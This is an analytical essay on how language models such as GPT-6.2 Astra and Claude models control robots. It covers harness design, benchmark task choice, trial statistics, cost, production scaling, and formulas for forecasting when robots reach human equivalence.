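Astra can specify the movements too. The harness sends it the instruction, an image from the robot's camera, and a list of tools, which are commands the model may use. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format. In a typical set-up, the call contains seven numbers that specify how to move, turn, and open or close the gripper, much as RT-2's output did. A low-level controller then calculates the angle required at each joint and drives the motors to move the joints to those angles. The harness then takes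 a new picture and repeats the cycle.

This cycle is slow because the model has to process an image and write a reply before every movement. In tests at Anthropic, a reply to one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, even when the model didn't reason first. At ten seconds a reply, a task with 40 small movements involves nearly seven minutes of waiting. If the harness lets the model send ten movements at a time, the task needs only four replies and the wait drops to 40 seconds. But the model can't see what happens between those ten movements, so if the first one knocks over a bottle, the arm still makes the other nine.

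### The same model with different controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on simulated arms, a simulated humanoid and a robot dog. They gave every model the same instructions, tried several kinds of control, and found that performance depended heavily on how the model controlled the robot. The table shows some of the results.

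| Robot and task | Control method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 40 kitchen tasks | Model sends each gripper movement | 0 to 5.5% success |
| Arm, 10 of those tasks | The same, plus a cursor that reports the object and distance at a point | Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% |
| Arm, 40 kitchen tasks | Model accepts or changes movements proposed by a specialised model | Far better than direct control |
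| Robot dog, balancing | Model writes a control program | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| Humanoid, standing up from the floor | Any method without a pretrained controller | No successes |

The cursor made the biggest difference for the least effort. It showed the model what object was at a given point and how far away it was. With it, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 16 of 50 trials instead of 3. Depth maps of the whole scene contain similar information but hardly helped. On the robot dog, a compass reading helped more consistently than any extra image. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models mainly needed help with orientation.

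The specialised model in the third row was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. Understanding Robots reports that it scores 86% on these tasks by itself, and that every language model that supervised it did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, lowered the score more than two older Claude models did because it too often replaced MolmoAct's good suggestions with its own. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts. Supervision therefore reduces performance on familiar tasks but improves it on unfamiliar ones, and a general-purpose robot would do both kinds.

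Language models can also control robots by writing code. *CaP-Bench* tests how well they do this on hundreds of simulated manipulation tasks, and introduces CaP-Agent0, a system that needs no robot training. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that CaP-Agent0 did about as well as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 when objects were in new positions. It did significantly better than π0.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions.

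Tests on a real robot dog revealed mistakes that a success rate doesn't show. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but misjudged it as safely to one side, so the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models could complete a lap of the office corridors. They missed turnings, or carried on as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. People rarely make such mistakes, and better control of the gripper wouldn't prevent them.

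Berman and colleagues also found uneven progress between model generations. When the models steered the simulated dog through a pretrained walking controller, performance jumped with Opus 4.5 and again with Mythos Preview, but stayed roughly flat across the versions between them. On a combined score for most of the other tests, Opus 4 got 0.115 and Mythos Preview, released about 11 months later, got 0.389. If we treat that score as a true measure of ability, ability doubled about every six months, more than three times the doubling time Robocurve estimated. The comparison predates Astra, so it doesn't rule out a faster pace since then.

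### A new harness, an old model

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, attempted the same six tasks in two harnesses, with 120 trials in each. It succeeded in 66% of trials in one (95% interval about 57% to 74%) and 97% in the other (about 92% to 99%), so chance can't explain the difference. The model was the same in both, so the improvement came from the software around it.

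Robocurve's bottle test shows what such a change can involve. Astra controlled physical robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve then gave it new tools, built with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, that let it adjust the speed of a movement and send several commands without waiting for another reply. The limit on calls to the model stayed the same. The results come from Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The last column shows how long each gain would take if the measure improved twofold every 54 days.

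| Measure | Original tools | New tools | Gain | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 times | 54 days |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.2 times | 111 days |
| Average AI processing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 | 13 times | 199 days |
| AI processing cost per success | About $329 | $12.72 | 26 times | 253 days |

The success result is the least certain, because a split as uneven as 5 and 10 would occur about 3% of the time even if both sets of tools were equally good. The fall in cost is much larger and suggests that the original tools wasted most of what Robocurve paid for the model.

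Gains like these can badly distort a trend line. Suppose an evaluator tests one model in the weaker harness and, three months later, tests a new model that is no more capable in the better harness. If the scores are 66% and 97%, failures drop from 34% to 3%, and the failure rate would appear to halve every 26 days. Without knowing whether Robocurve kept its harness fixed, outsiders can't tell how much of the 54-day pace comes from better models.

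To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to run old models in the new harness as well. Even that may not produce a single doubling time, because a change that helps one model can hurt another. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the robot dog's forward view with a camera that followed it from behind, Mythos Preview gained 10.7 points out of 100 and Opus 4.6 lost 3.6, which widened the gap between the two generations by about 14 points.

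A better harness is real progress for someone who buys the robot, because a robot that takes four minutes is better than one that takes 16, whatever the reason. But it is hard to extrapolate from these gains. The new tools saved time mainly by removing pauses, and once a robot is moving almost continuously, there are few pauses left to remove. Some harnesses still have a lot of idle time to cut. Laurente-Ticong notes that in a recent simulated test of humanoids, the robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving. We should therefore expect more sudden gains from software over the next year or so, and they will look like acceleration on a chart.

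### How the choice of tasks sets the score

The November experiment used the six tasks on which an earlier Astra had scored highest, so a score of 97% is little evidence of how well the new system would do on harder tasks. It also leaves almost no room to measure the next model, since even a perfect one would gain only three points. Choosing tasks by their past scores also introduces a bias. With a limited number of trials, some tasks look easy partly because the model was lucky, and those scores tend to fall when someone repeats the test. Comparing the new scores with the old ones would therefore tend to understate the new harness's improvement, so this bias can't explain it.

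The choice of tasks can also affect which model ranks first. In September, Astra briefly led the leaderboard of *RoboDojo* (2026), ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. RoboDojo is a benchmark by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and elsewhere. Its simulated part has 42 tasks in five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and "open" tasks. The eight open tasks require skills that robots have practised, but with new instructions or in new combinations.

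Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* breaks down the results by task. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where a small error in the path can stop the tube from going in. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. Astra came first because enough of the 42 tasks needed general knowledge. If the test had included a couple more of the tasks it was bad at, another model might have come first.

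Adding a few tasks to a benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the models themselves don't change. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on ten knowledge tasks and 25% on the other 32, while model B succeeds 20% of the time on the knowledge tasks and 45% on the others. A averages 40.5% and B 39.0%. If the benchmark adds two precision tasks on which A succeeds 10% of the time and B 60%, B leads with 40.0% to A's 39.1%.

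RoboDojo's organisers have since put systems like Astra and specialised models on separate leaderboards. Each list is now easier to read, but neither is a general measure of robot ability. Understanding Robots points out that companies building language models all try to improve coding and computer work, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, and a single figure such as METR's time horizon can summarise their ability fairly well. But robot companies train for different jobs, and success at stacking blocks doesn't predict success at folding shirts. A doubling time for "real-world tasks" may therefore depend heavily on which tasks are included.

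### How much can 20 trials show?

Tests on real robots are small because someone has to reset the table after every attempt. The start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials of Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots, or about 18 trials per robot per day. Robocurve uses six tasks, and RoboDojo's real-world part has 18. A typical benchmark runs dozens of trials per task. The November experiment averaged 20 trials per task in each harness. The table shows the 95% intervals around some success rates for 20 and 100 trials.

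| Observed success rate | 20 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30–70% | 40–60% |
| 75% | 53–89% | 66–82% |
| 95% | 76–99% | 89–98% |
| 100% | 84–100% | 96–100% |

Twenty trials are too few to reliably distinguish a robot that works 75% of the time from one that works 90% of the time, because their typical results, 15 and 18 successes, could differ by chance. If two models have true success rates of 70% and 85%, the worse one will match or beat the better one in about one in six such comparisons.

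Errors of this size also make doubling times very uncertain. Suppose the 5% and 95% success rates on the block task each come from 20 trials, so that successes rose from 1 to 19. That improvement is far too large to be luck, but the 95% interval for the 19-fold increase runs from about 3-fold to 130-fold, or from 1.5 to 7 doublings. For models released three months apart, the doubling time could be anywhere from 13 to 60 days.

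High reliability takes many more trials to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 consecutive successes. At Pantograph's pace, that takes nearly three days for a single task, and showing 99.9% would take about four weeks. Small tests can detect when a robot first becomes able to do a task, but they can't measure the later doublings in reliability that determine whether a business can depend on it.

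### Humanoids, laundry and complete jobs

Simulation makes it practical to test many models under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released AA-Robotics-Sim on 25 November 2026. It tests nine language models, each controlling a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models write code to direct the robot while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may save notes, then is tested on ten household and industrial tasks in rooms it hasn't seen.

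GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 57.5. The scores include partial credit, but Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it succeeded on all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

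Most of the failures involved grasping. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once. The results fit Moravec's paradox, since the best model could use an abacus but couldn't pick up a shirt.

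The same test contains some of the best evidence that language models are getting better at controlling robots quickly. It includes earlier and later versions of three models, all with the same tasks and tools:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 54% |
| Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 62% |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (version 5.1) | 57.5 (version 5.2) | 98% |

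GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than 12 weeks before the results, so the Astra line's score was doubling at least once every 133 days. No change of harness can explain these gains. But because of partial credit, 60 points don't represent twice the ability of 30, and a score of 71 can rise by only half a doubling before it reaches 100. Measuring further progress in grasping laundry would then require a different scale.

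Complete jobs are harder than separate tasks. Robots' Last Exam, another test of language models, includes 16 complete workflows, and none of the nine models tested in a robot body finished any of them. On 80 separate tasks, the best result was 46 successes, or 58%. Compounding errors could explain much of this gap. If each workflow consisted of five tasks, each with a 58% chance of success, a robot would finish about 6% of workflows and have roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing none of the 16. To finish half the workflows, it would need to succeed at 87% of the separate tasks.

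This also means success on complete workflows may rise suddenly after a long period at zero. In the five-task example, raising success on each task from 58% to 95% would take the completion rate from 6% to 77%. A forecaster tracking only workflows would see no progress and then a leap, while one tracking only separate tasks would see less than one doubling. Neither measure alone is a good guide to when a robot could do the job.

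### Speed and cost beside specialised models

Specialised robot models are still much faster than language models. In August, Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl and then put a block in the bowl, without being told to move the paper. Robocurve found the next day that Claude Opus 5 could do this too, but Understanding Robots reports that it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialised model. Closing that 60-fold gap would take nearly six doublings in speed, or more than ten months even if speed doubled every 54 days.

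The difference comes largely from model size. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The largest specialised models in wide use have about 15 billion. Outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions, far too many to run on board a robot, so it also needs an internet connection.

A robot arm bolted to a table can stay still while it waits for a language model's next reply, but a legged robot would fall over. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second. The models they tested could make one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out how to move the legs, so the balancing results don't include the effect of this delay. Using a separate controller for balance avoids the problem for walking, but not for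 other tasks that need fast reactions, such as catching a plate that is slipping from the robot's hand.

For tasks that can wait, cost may matter more than speed. With the new tools, standing three bottles upright took four minutes and cost $12.72 for the AI alone, or about $190 an hour. A worker paid $20 an hour who did the same task in ten seconds would cost about six cents. A specialised model can run on a computer such as NVIDIA's $3,499 Jetson Thor if it is small enough. The computer costs around 60 cents an hour, including electricity, if its price is spread over 6,000 working hours.

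Language models can still be cheaper for tasks that a robot does only a few times, because nobody has to collect training data first. Nine hours of teleoperation, typical for a chore in the first Humanoid Olympics, costs $270 at $30 an hour. At $12.72 an attempt, Astra would reach that cost after about 21 attempts. With the original tools, it would have reached it by the second attempt. As these models get cheaper to run, they therefore become worth using for more of the occasional jobs that specialised models handle badly.

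Robocurve expects language models to overtake specialised ones soon, according to DonanımHaber. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, also thinks a single large model could do both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it reacts too slowly when its surroundings change and a robot needs a local model in case the connection fails. Shen's argument is stronger for fast or repetitive work. Astra can already save someone from having to train a robot for an odd job on a workbench, provided a four-minute wait does no harm and the job doesn't require a firm grip on anything soft.

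## Whether one generation of robots speeds up the next

Robocurve made Astra about four times as fast at standing bottles upright by building new tools with an AI coding assistant. If each generation of robots or models did more of the work of making its successor, progress could accelerate even if companies hired no extra engineers. This would require each generation to shorten the work of making the next one, not just to be better than the last. In this section, a generation is a new version of a robot's body or of the model that controls it. The section tracks the time between versions, which does not by itself measure any part of human equivalence.

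### A model of generation intervals

Suppose the first new generation takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. The first n generations then take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, or simply T × n if r is 1. The table assumes a first interval of 24 months.

| r | Generations finished in ten years | Length of the tenth interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 10 years |
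| 1 | 5 | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | No limit | 3 months |

If r is above 1, each generation takes longer than the last and progress slows. If r is 0.8 and the first interval is 24 months, all the intervals together add up to no more than 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120 months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into ten years. The 30th would take about a day. Nobody can design, build and test a robot that fast, so some limit must raise r back towards 1. Moravec assumed this kind of acceleration in his 2003 schedule, which put 13, 10 and 7 years between his four generations, giving an r of 0.7 to 0.8.

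Recent release dates give a mixed picture:

| Series | Releases | Intervals | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoids (01, 02, 03) | March 2023, August 2024, October 2025 | 17 and 14 months | 0.8 |
| Physical Intelligence's models (π0, π0.5, π0.6) | October 2024, April 2025, November 2025 | 6 and 7 months | 1.2 |
| Generalist AI's models (GEN-0, GEN-1, GEN-1.5) | November 2025, April 2026, August 2026 | 5 and 4 months | 0.8 |

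Moving one release by two months could reverse any of these ratios. Companies also decide what counts as a new version. Even a reliably low r wouldn't prove that robots were speeding up their own development, because a company can shorten its intervals by hiring more people. Proving it would require evidence that the new version would have taken longer to develop without help from the old one.

### AI that writes robot software

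A coding agent can use a simulator, test results and a task description to write control software or a training plan for the next robot. Other companies improve the underlying AI models for reasons unrelated to robotics, so robotics could speed up this way without any contribution from robots.

The gains shrink once most of the remaining work happens on physical machines. Suppose a new robot model takes 12 months, with six spent at computers and six testing and collecting data on robots. If AI doubles the speed of the computer work with each generation, the intervals will be 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months. The ratio r of each interval to the previous one starts at 0.75 but reaches 0.9 by the third step, and no interval can fall below six months.

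AI agents are learning faster on computer tasks. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the research group of TikTok's original owner, contains 134 tasks and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. An agent submits its work, gets a score or a diagnosis, and tries again. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent working, S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39 points out of 100 after two hours and 51 after twelve. In a separate test on 17 tasks, it scored 43 after working continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts, so it was learning from experience as well as getting more chances to be lucky.

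To compare model generations, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly low, at around 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. This learning speed grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. It can't keep doubling for long, because the maximum score is 100.

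*EdgeBench* covers six families of tasks, which are science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematical proof, and games, but not robotics. It also excludes tasks that were hard mainly because of vision. Feedback is much quicker on a computer than on a robot. In one run, an agent analysing gravitational waves made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. One robot would need more than 12 days to make as many attempts at the pace of Pantograph's tests, about 18 trials per robot per day. *EdgeBench* is therefore good evidence that agents are getting better at using quick feedback, but weak evidence about how fast robots will learn.

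### Could language models leapfrog robot research?

Language models and robotics are only weakly linked, as the Foundation for American Innovation argued, because the small language models in robots already interpret instructions well enough, and a smarter model doesn't necessarily help a robot pick up a cup.

The full essay, in the newsletter ameliakmichael, argues that much more capable language models could still overtake current robot research by changing how researchers train robots. The models might build simulations with realistic friction, work out the hand movements missing from existing videos, or invent methods that need far less data. A laboratory could then train a much better robot soon after a new language model came out, without spending years on teleoperation. Scaling laws fitted to today's methods wouldn't predict this, so a forecast based on them could greatly underestimate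 the pace of progress.

Astra can already control robot arms, but there is less evidence that language models can transform training. According to the essay, coding agents had not dramatically accelerated robotics as of August 2026, although they were very useful in neighbouring fields. This may be because progress in robotics requires new real-world data.

Figure's results from September 2026 fit that explanation. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version that had not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the improvement came from the recordings. A leapfrog is still possible, but it would have to reduce the need for such recordings or extract the same information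 from existing videos.

### Robots that collect data

Robots at work can record training data for the next model. If that model makes robots more useful, customers will buy more of them and the data will accumulate faster. AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store, where people operate robots by remote control to produce training data. William Shi, who heads the company's European operations, told the Hindustan Times that selling more robots was a better long-term solution.

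A Californian robotics executive quoted in the same article estimates that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains videos. This seems wrong if data is measured in hours. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 30,000 every hour, while 10,000 robots running nonstop would record only 10,000 hours in that time. The comparison might work if he counted each camera and sensor separately.

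Repetition in training data is a bigger problem than volume. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, sends out cleaners wearing sensors to collect it. The first three-hour visit to a home is free, but later visits cost the customer $10 an hour because repeated recordings are less valuable to the company. This pricing suggests that data from a single home quickly loses value.

A factory robot that does one job all year produces even more repetitive data. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its second-generation robot ran for more than 1,250 hours at a plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. This work can show which components break, and Figure plans to apply the lessons to Figure 03, but 90,000 similar placements probably teach a model little about unrelated tasks such as making beds.

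Companies can also exaggerate the size of the fleet. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive claimed that a "fleet" was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had only practised a limited chore outside working hours until some time in March, when a single robot began doing the same chore during production.

By April 2026 Figure had made more than 350 of its third-generation robots. Their uses included internal development and data collection, according to Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled*. Robots that the company keeps can speed up the next model, but it has to pay for the data they collect, so its budget limits how fast the fleet can grow.

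### Sales that pay for the next robot

Sales can speed up the next generation by paying for research and by lowering the cost of each robot. The Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Only 921 were full-size. The growth rates in the article imply that UBTECH sold 45 full-size humanoids in the same period a year earlier, and that their average price has since fallen 25%, from about 850,000 yuan to 640,000. A change in the mix of models could explain part of the fall. If that pace continued, the price would halve in about two and a half years.

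A redesign can cut costs much faster than an increase in production volume can. Koetsier reports in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* that Figure 03's components cost 90% less than Figure 02's. One reason may be that Figure switched from milling parts to making them in steel moulds, which cut the time from more than a week to 20 seconds, according to heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*. But a company can make that switch only once for each part, so Figure can't expect another 90% saving from it in the next generation.

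Research money still comes largely from investors. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, raised more than $900 million for its robotics business before delivering any of its IRON humanoids to customers, according to Dnews' *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ IRON της XPENG περπατά αυτόνομα*. Investors can speed up development long before sales do, but they may stop investing if customers don't appear. UBTECH's new factory can make 10,000 robots a year, more than five times the company's recent sales rate for full-size robots. Analysts doubt the market can absorb that many in the near term, according to Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*.

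### Robots that build robots

Several companies now use their own humanoids to help make more humanoids. The table draws on Gasgoo's account of UBTECH, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), and two reports on XPeng: Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) and Richman's *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (2026).

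| Company | Work its humanoids do | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH | Unstacking, palletising, loading and transport | Not disclosed |
| XPeng | Assisting in IRON's manufacture, according to the company | Over 80% of core processes are automated, but this doesn't mean humanoids do them |
| 1X | Stocking parts for technicians and basic warehouse work | The factory has more than 200 human staff |

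Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) says that UBTECH has not revealed how much of the production work its robots do by themselves. Khaama Press describes robots picking up and installing small components, but Gasgoo lists collaborative arms among the factory's equipment, and those arms may be the robots doing this work. At 1X, purpose-built machines do the most precise work, such as inserting the fixed part of a motor into its housing. Figure's 2025 factory plan, *BotQ*, announced that humanoids would assemble key components. Evidence from the other factories suggests that humanoids still mostly carry things.

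If robots do a share s of the labour, each human worker can produce 1 / (1 − s) times as many robots as before. If s is 5%, output per worker rises by about 5%. Doubling it requires robots to do half the work, and a tenfold increase requires 90%. Using humanoids to carry boxes therefore adds little to the speed of production, even if every robot factory does it.

Ordinary industrial arms have helped make other robots for years without causing explosive growth, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The paper estimates that production of arms doubles about every eight years. The number of industrial robots in use is growing at nearly the same rate. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, Market Business News reports. The arms still depend on people to program them and do the jobs they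 can't.

### How fast could a robot workforce double?

Pantograph's cofounder Alex Gajewski expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself, the Hindustan Times reported. He argues that AI models can already plan long jobs, so as soon as a robot can reliably perform individual dexterous movements, it will be able to chain them together.

Reliability is the weak point in this argument. If assembling a robot takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, getting each step right 99% of the time would produce a working robot in less than 1% of attempts. For nine out of ten robots to work, the success rate per step would have to be 99.98%. A real factory could accept more errors, because inspections can catch mistakes before they ruin the robot. But in February 2026 robots still couldn't assemble flat-pack furniture without a person putting in the screws.

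If Gajewski is right, the shortage of assembly workers would end quickly. 1X wants its 200 or so factory employees to produce 10,000 robots a year, which is about 40 hours of work per robot. A humanoid working 20 hours a day at a quarter of a person's speed could do that work in eight days. A workforce of such robots could double every eight days if it had unlimited machines, materials and purchased parts. In practice it would run short of these almost immediately, so a realistic estimate has to include the rest of the economy.

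Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes such an estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and argues that it could then run robots that replace human labour. Today, extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. If factories could also make robots to staff them, the economy could put much more of its output into growth.

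Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and combined them with data on their equipment and buildings. In its textbook form, the calculation solves

x = Ax + gBx

where x is a list of every industry's output, A is what each unit of output uses up, B is the equipment and buildings it requires, and g is the growth rate. The equation says that everything the economy produces either replaces what production has used up or adds new capacity. The doubling time is ln 2 / g.

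| Assumption | Doubling time of physical output |
|---|---|
| Maximum reinvestment, with 2017 methods | About a year |
| The same, including construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |

Growth would be slower at first because the economy has few autonomous robots today. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The cost of robots hardly matters, because robots and computer chips make up a small share of total output. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

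These estimates assume machines can already do people's work, so they can't show when that will happen. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But today's language models take seconds to respond and often fail to grasp objects, so dexterous work could be automated much later than desk work. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

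The calculation also keeps technology fixed, so the economy gets more robots rather than better ones. Output doubles at a steady rate once the build-out is over, so r is about 1. Binder expects technology to improve greatly within a few doublings, but he doesn't estimate how fast.

### Motors, minerals and factories

Denain and Rivière estimated how fast humanoid production could grow with people still running the factories. They put output in 2025 at about 16,000 robots, doubling every six months. The first serious shortage would probably be of precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, a limit they would reach in mid-2028 if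 production kept doubling at the same rate. Servo motors would limit production to about 4.5 million a year.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a rush of demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Capable robots could shorten these delays, but only after people had built the first few million.

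Minerals are a weaker constraint, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's tables and even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Long construction times slow growth but don't stop it. If a mine takes three years to open and demand doubles every year, builders have to plan for eight times today's demand, which ties up more machinery and workers before the mine produces anything.

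### Tooling, wear and product cycles

Mass production can make it harder to introduce a new generation of robots. A steel mould produces a part in 20 seconds, but changing the part's shape may require another expensive mould. 1X keeps a separate line for prototypes, where engineers can get a physical part within hours of finishing a drawing. The company says its first NEO humanoid took a year to go from computer drawings to first steps, and the latest version took a month.

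Making one stage twelve times faster speeds up the whole cycle by a smaller factor. If that stage takes 12 months of a 24-month generation, the total falls to 13 months. Making the stage twelve times faster again would save less than one more month.

Durability testing is one stage that is hard to shorten. Testing a wire to Reflex's target of 20 million bends takes about 7.6 months at one bend per second, running day and night. Testing more wires at once gives better statistics but doesn't age each wire faster. If no generation could take less than 7.6 months, the r = 0.8 model would produce ten generations in ten years instead of infinitely many. Engineers can shorten the test by bending wires faster or testing only the parts they have changed, but faster bending can heat a wire and cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use.

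Production schedules also slip. When XPeng opened its humanoid line in September 2026, it aimed for mass production by the end of the year. By late November the start date had moved to January 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*. XPeng had already built eight prototype versions in eight years, and it plans to test IRON in its own stores and industrial parks before selling it more widely.

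Releasing robots faster also leaves a company less time to learn how each one ages before it designs the next. Figure began retiring Figure 02 only after it had released Figure 03, so anything it learned from the older robots' last months of work came too late for the original design of Figure 03. Figure can change later batches of Figure 03, but some lessons may have to wait for Figure 04, which *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель* reports is already in development.

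## Forecasting the date of human equivalence

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend usually assume a constant doubling time, since nobody has yet measured how much one generation of robots speeds up the next. The date then follows from a short formula:

years to go = log₂(target ÷ present level) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If a robot runs for 20 hours between failures and its owner needs 160, the ratio is 8, so the robot needs three more doublings.

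Suppose today's best robot has a five-minute time horizon at 50% success and the target is an eight-hour horizon at 99%. Going from five minutes to eight hours is a 96-fold increase, or 6.6 doublings. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% requires another 69-fold increase in the 50% horizon if failures come at a constant rate, which adds 6.1 doublings. The table shows how long the total of 12.7 doublings would take at three rates: Robocurve's claim for language models that control robots, METR's long-run trend for software tasks, and METR's estimate for Tesla's self-driving software. The other rows each change one assumption.

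| Assumptions | Doublings | Years at 54 days each | Years at 7 months each | Years at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes at 50% to eight hours at 99% | 12.7 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| Present horizon is ten minutes | 11.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Target is one hour at 99% | 9.7 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Target is eight hours at 50% | 6.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Target is eight hours at 99.9% | 16.0 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 27 |

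The doubling time has by far the largest effect on the forecast, because the formula multiplies by it directly and published estimates of it differ by a factor of 11. The other inputs are inside the logarithm, which shrinks errors, so a twofold error in the present horizon changes the wait by only 8%. The required success rate has the second-largest effect, and raising it from 50% to 99.9% makes the wait about 2.4 times as long.

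Steady exponential growth can still leave a target centuries away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives an example from quantum computing in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). In 2001, a group at IBM used a quantum computer to factor 15, a 4-bit number. By late 2024, the largest number anyone had factored this way had 35 bits, which amounts to 31 doublings in 23 years. The smallest keys in the widely used RSA encryption system have 1,024 bits. Brooks says it could take another 500 years to reach them at that pace, though calculating from his figures gives more than 700.

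### What a perfect fit leaves out

Human equivalence covers a set of tasks, so robots reach it only when they can do every task in the set. Suppose a job has ten tasks, nine of which need five more doublings and one of which needs 12.7. At seven months per doubling, robots could do nine of the tasks in about three years but would need 7.4 years to do all ten. A forecast based on the average across the ten tasks would be 3.4 years, which is four years too early.

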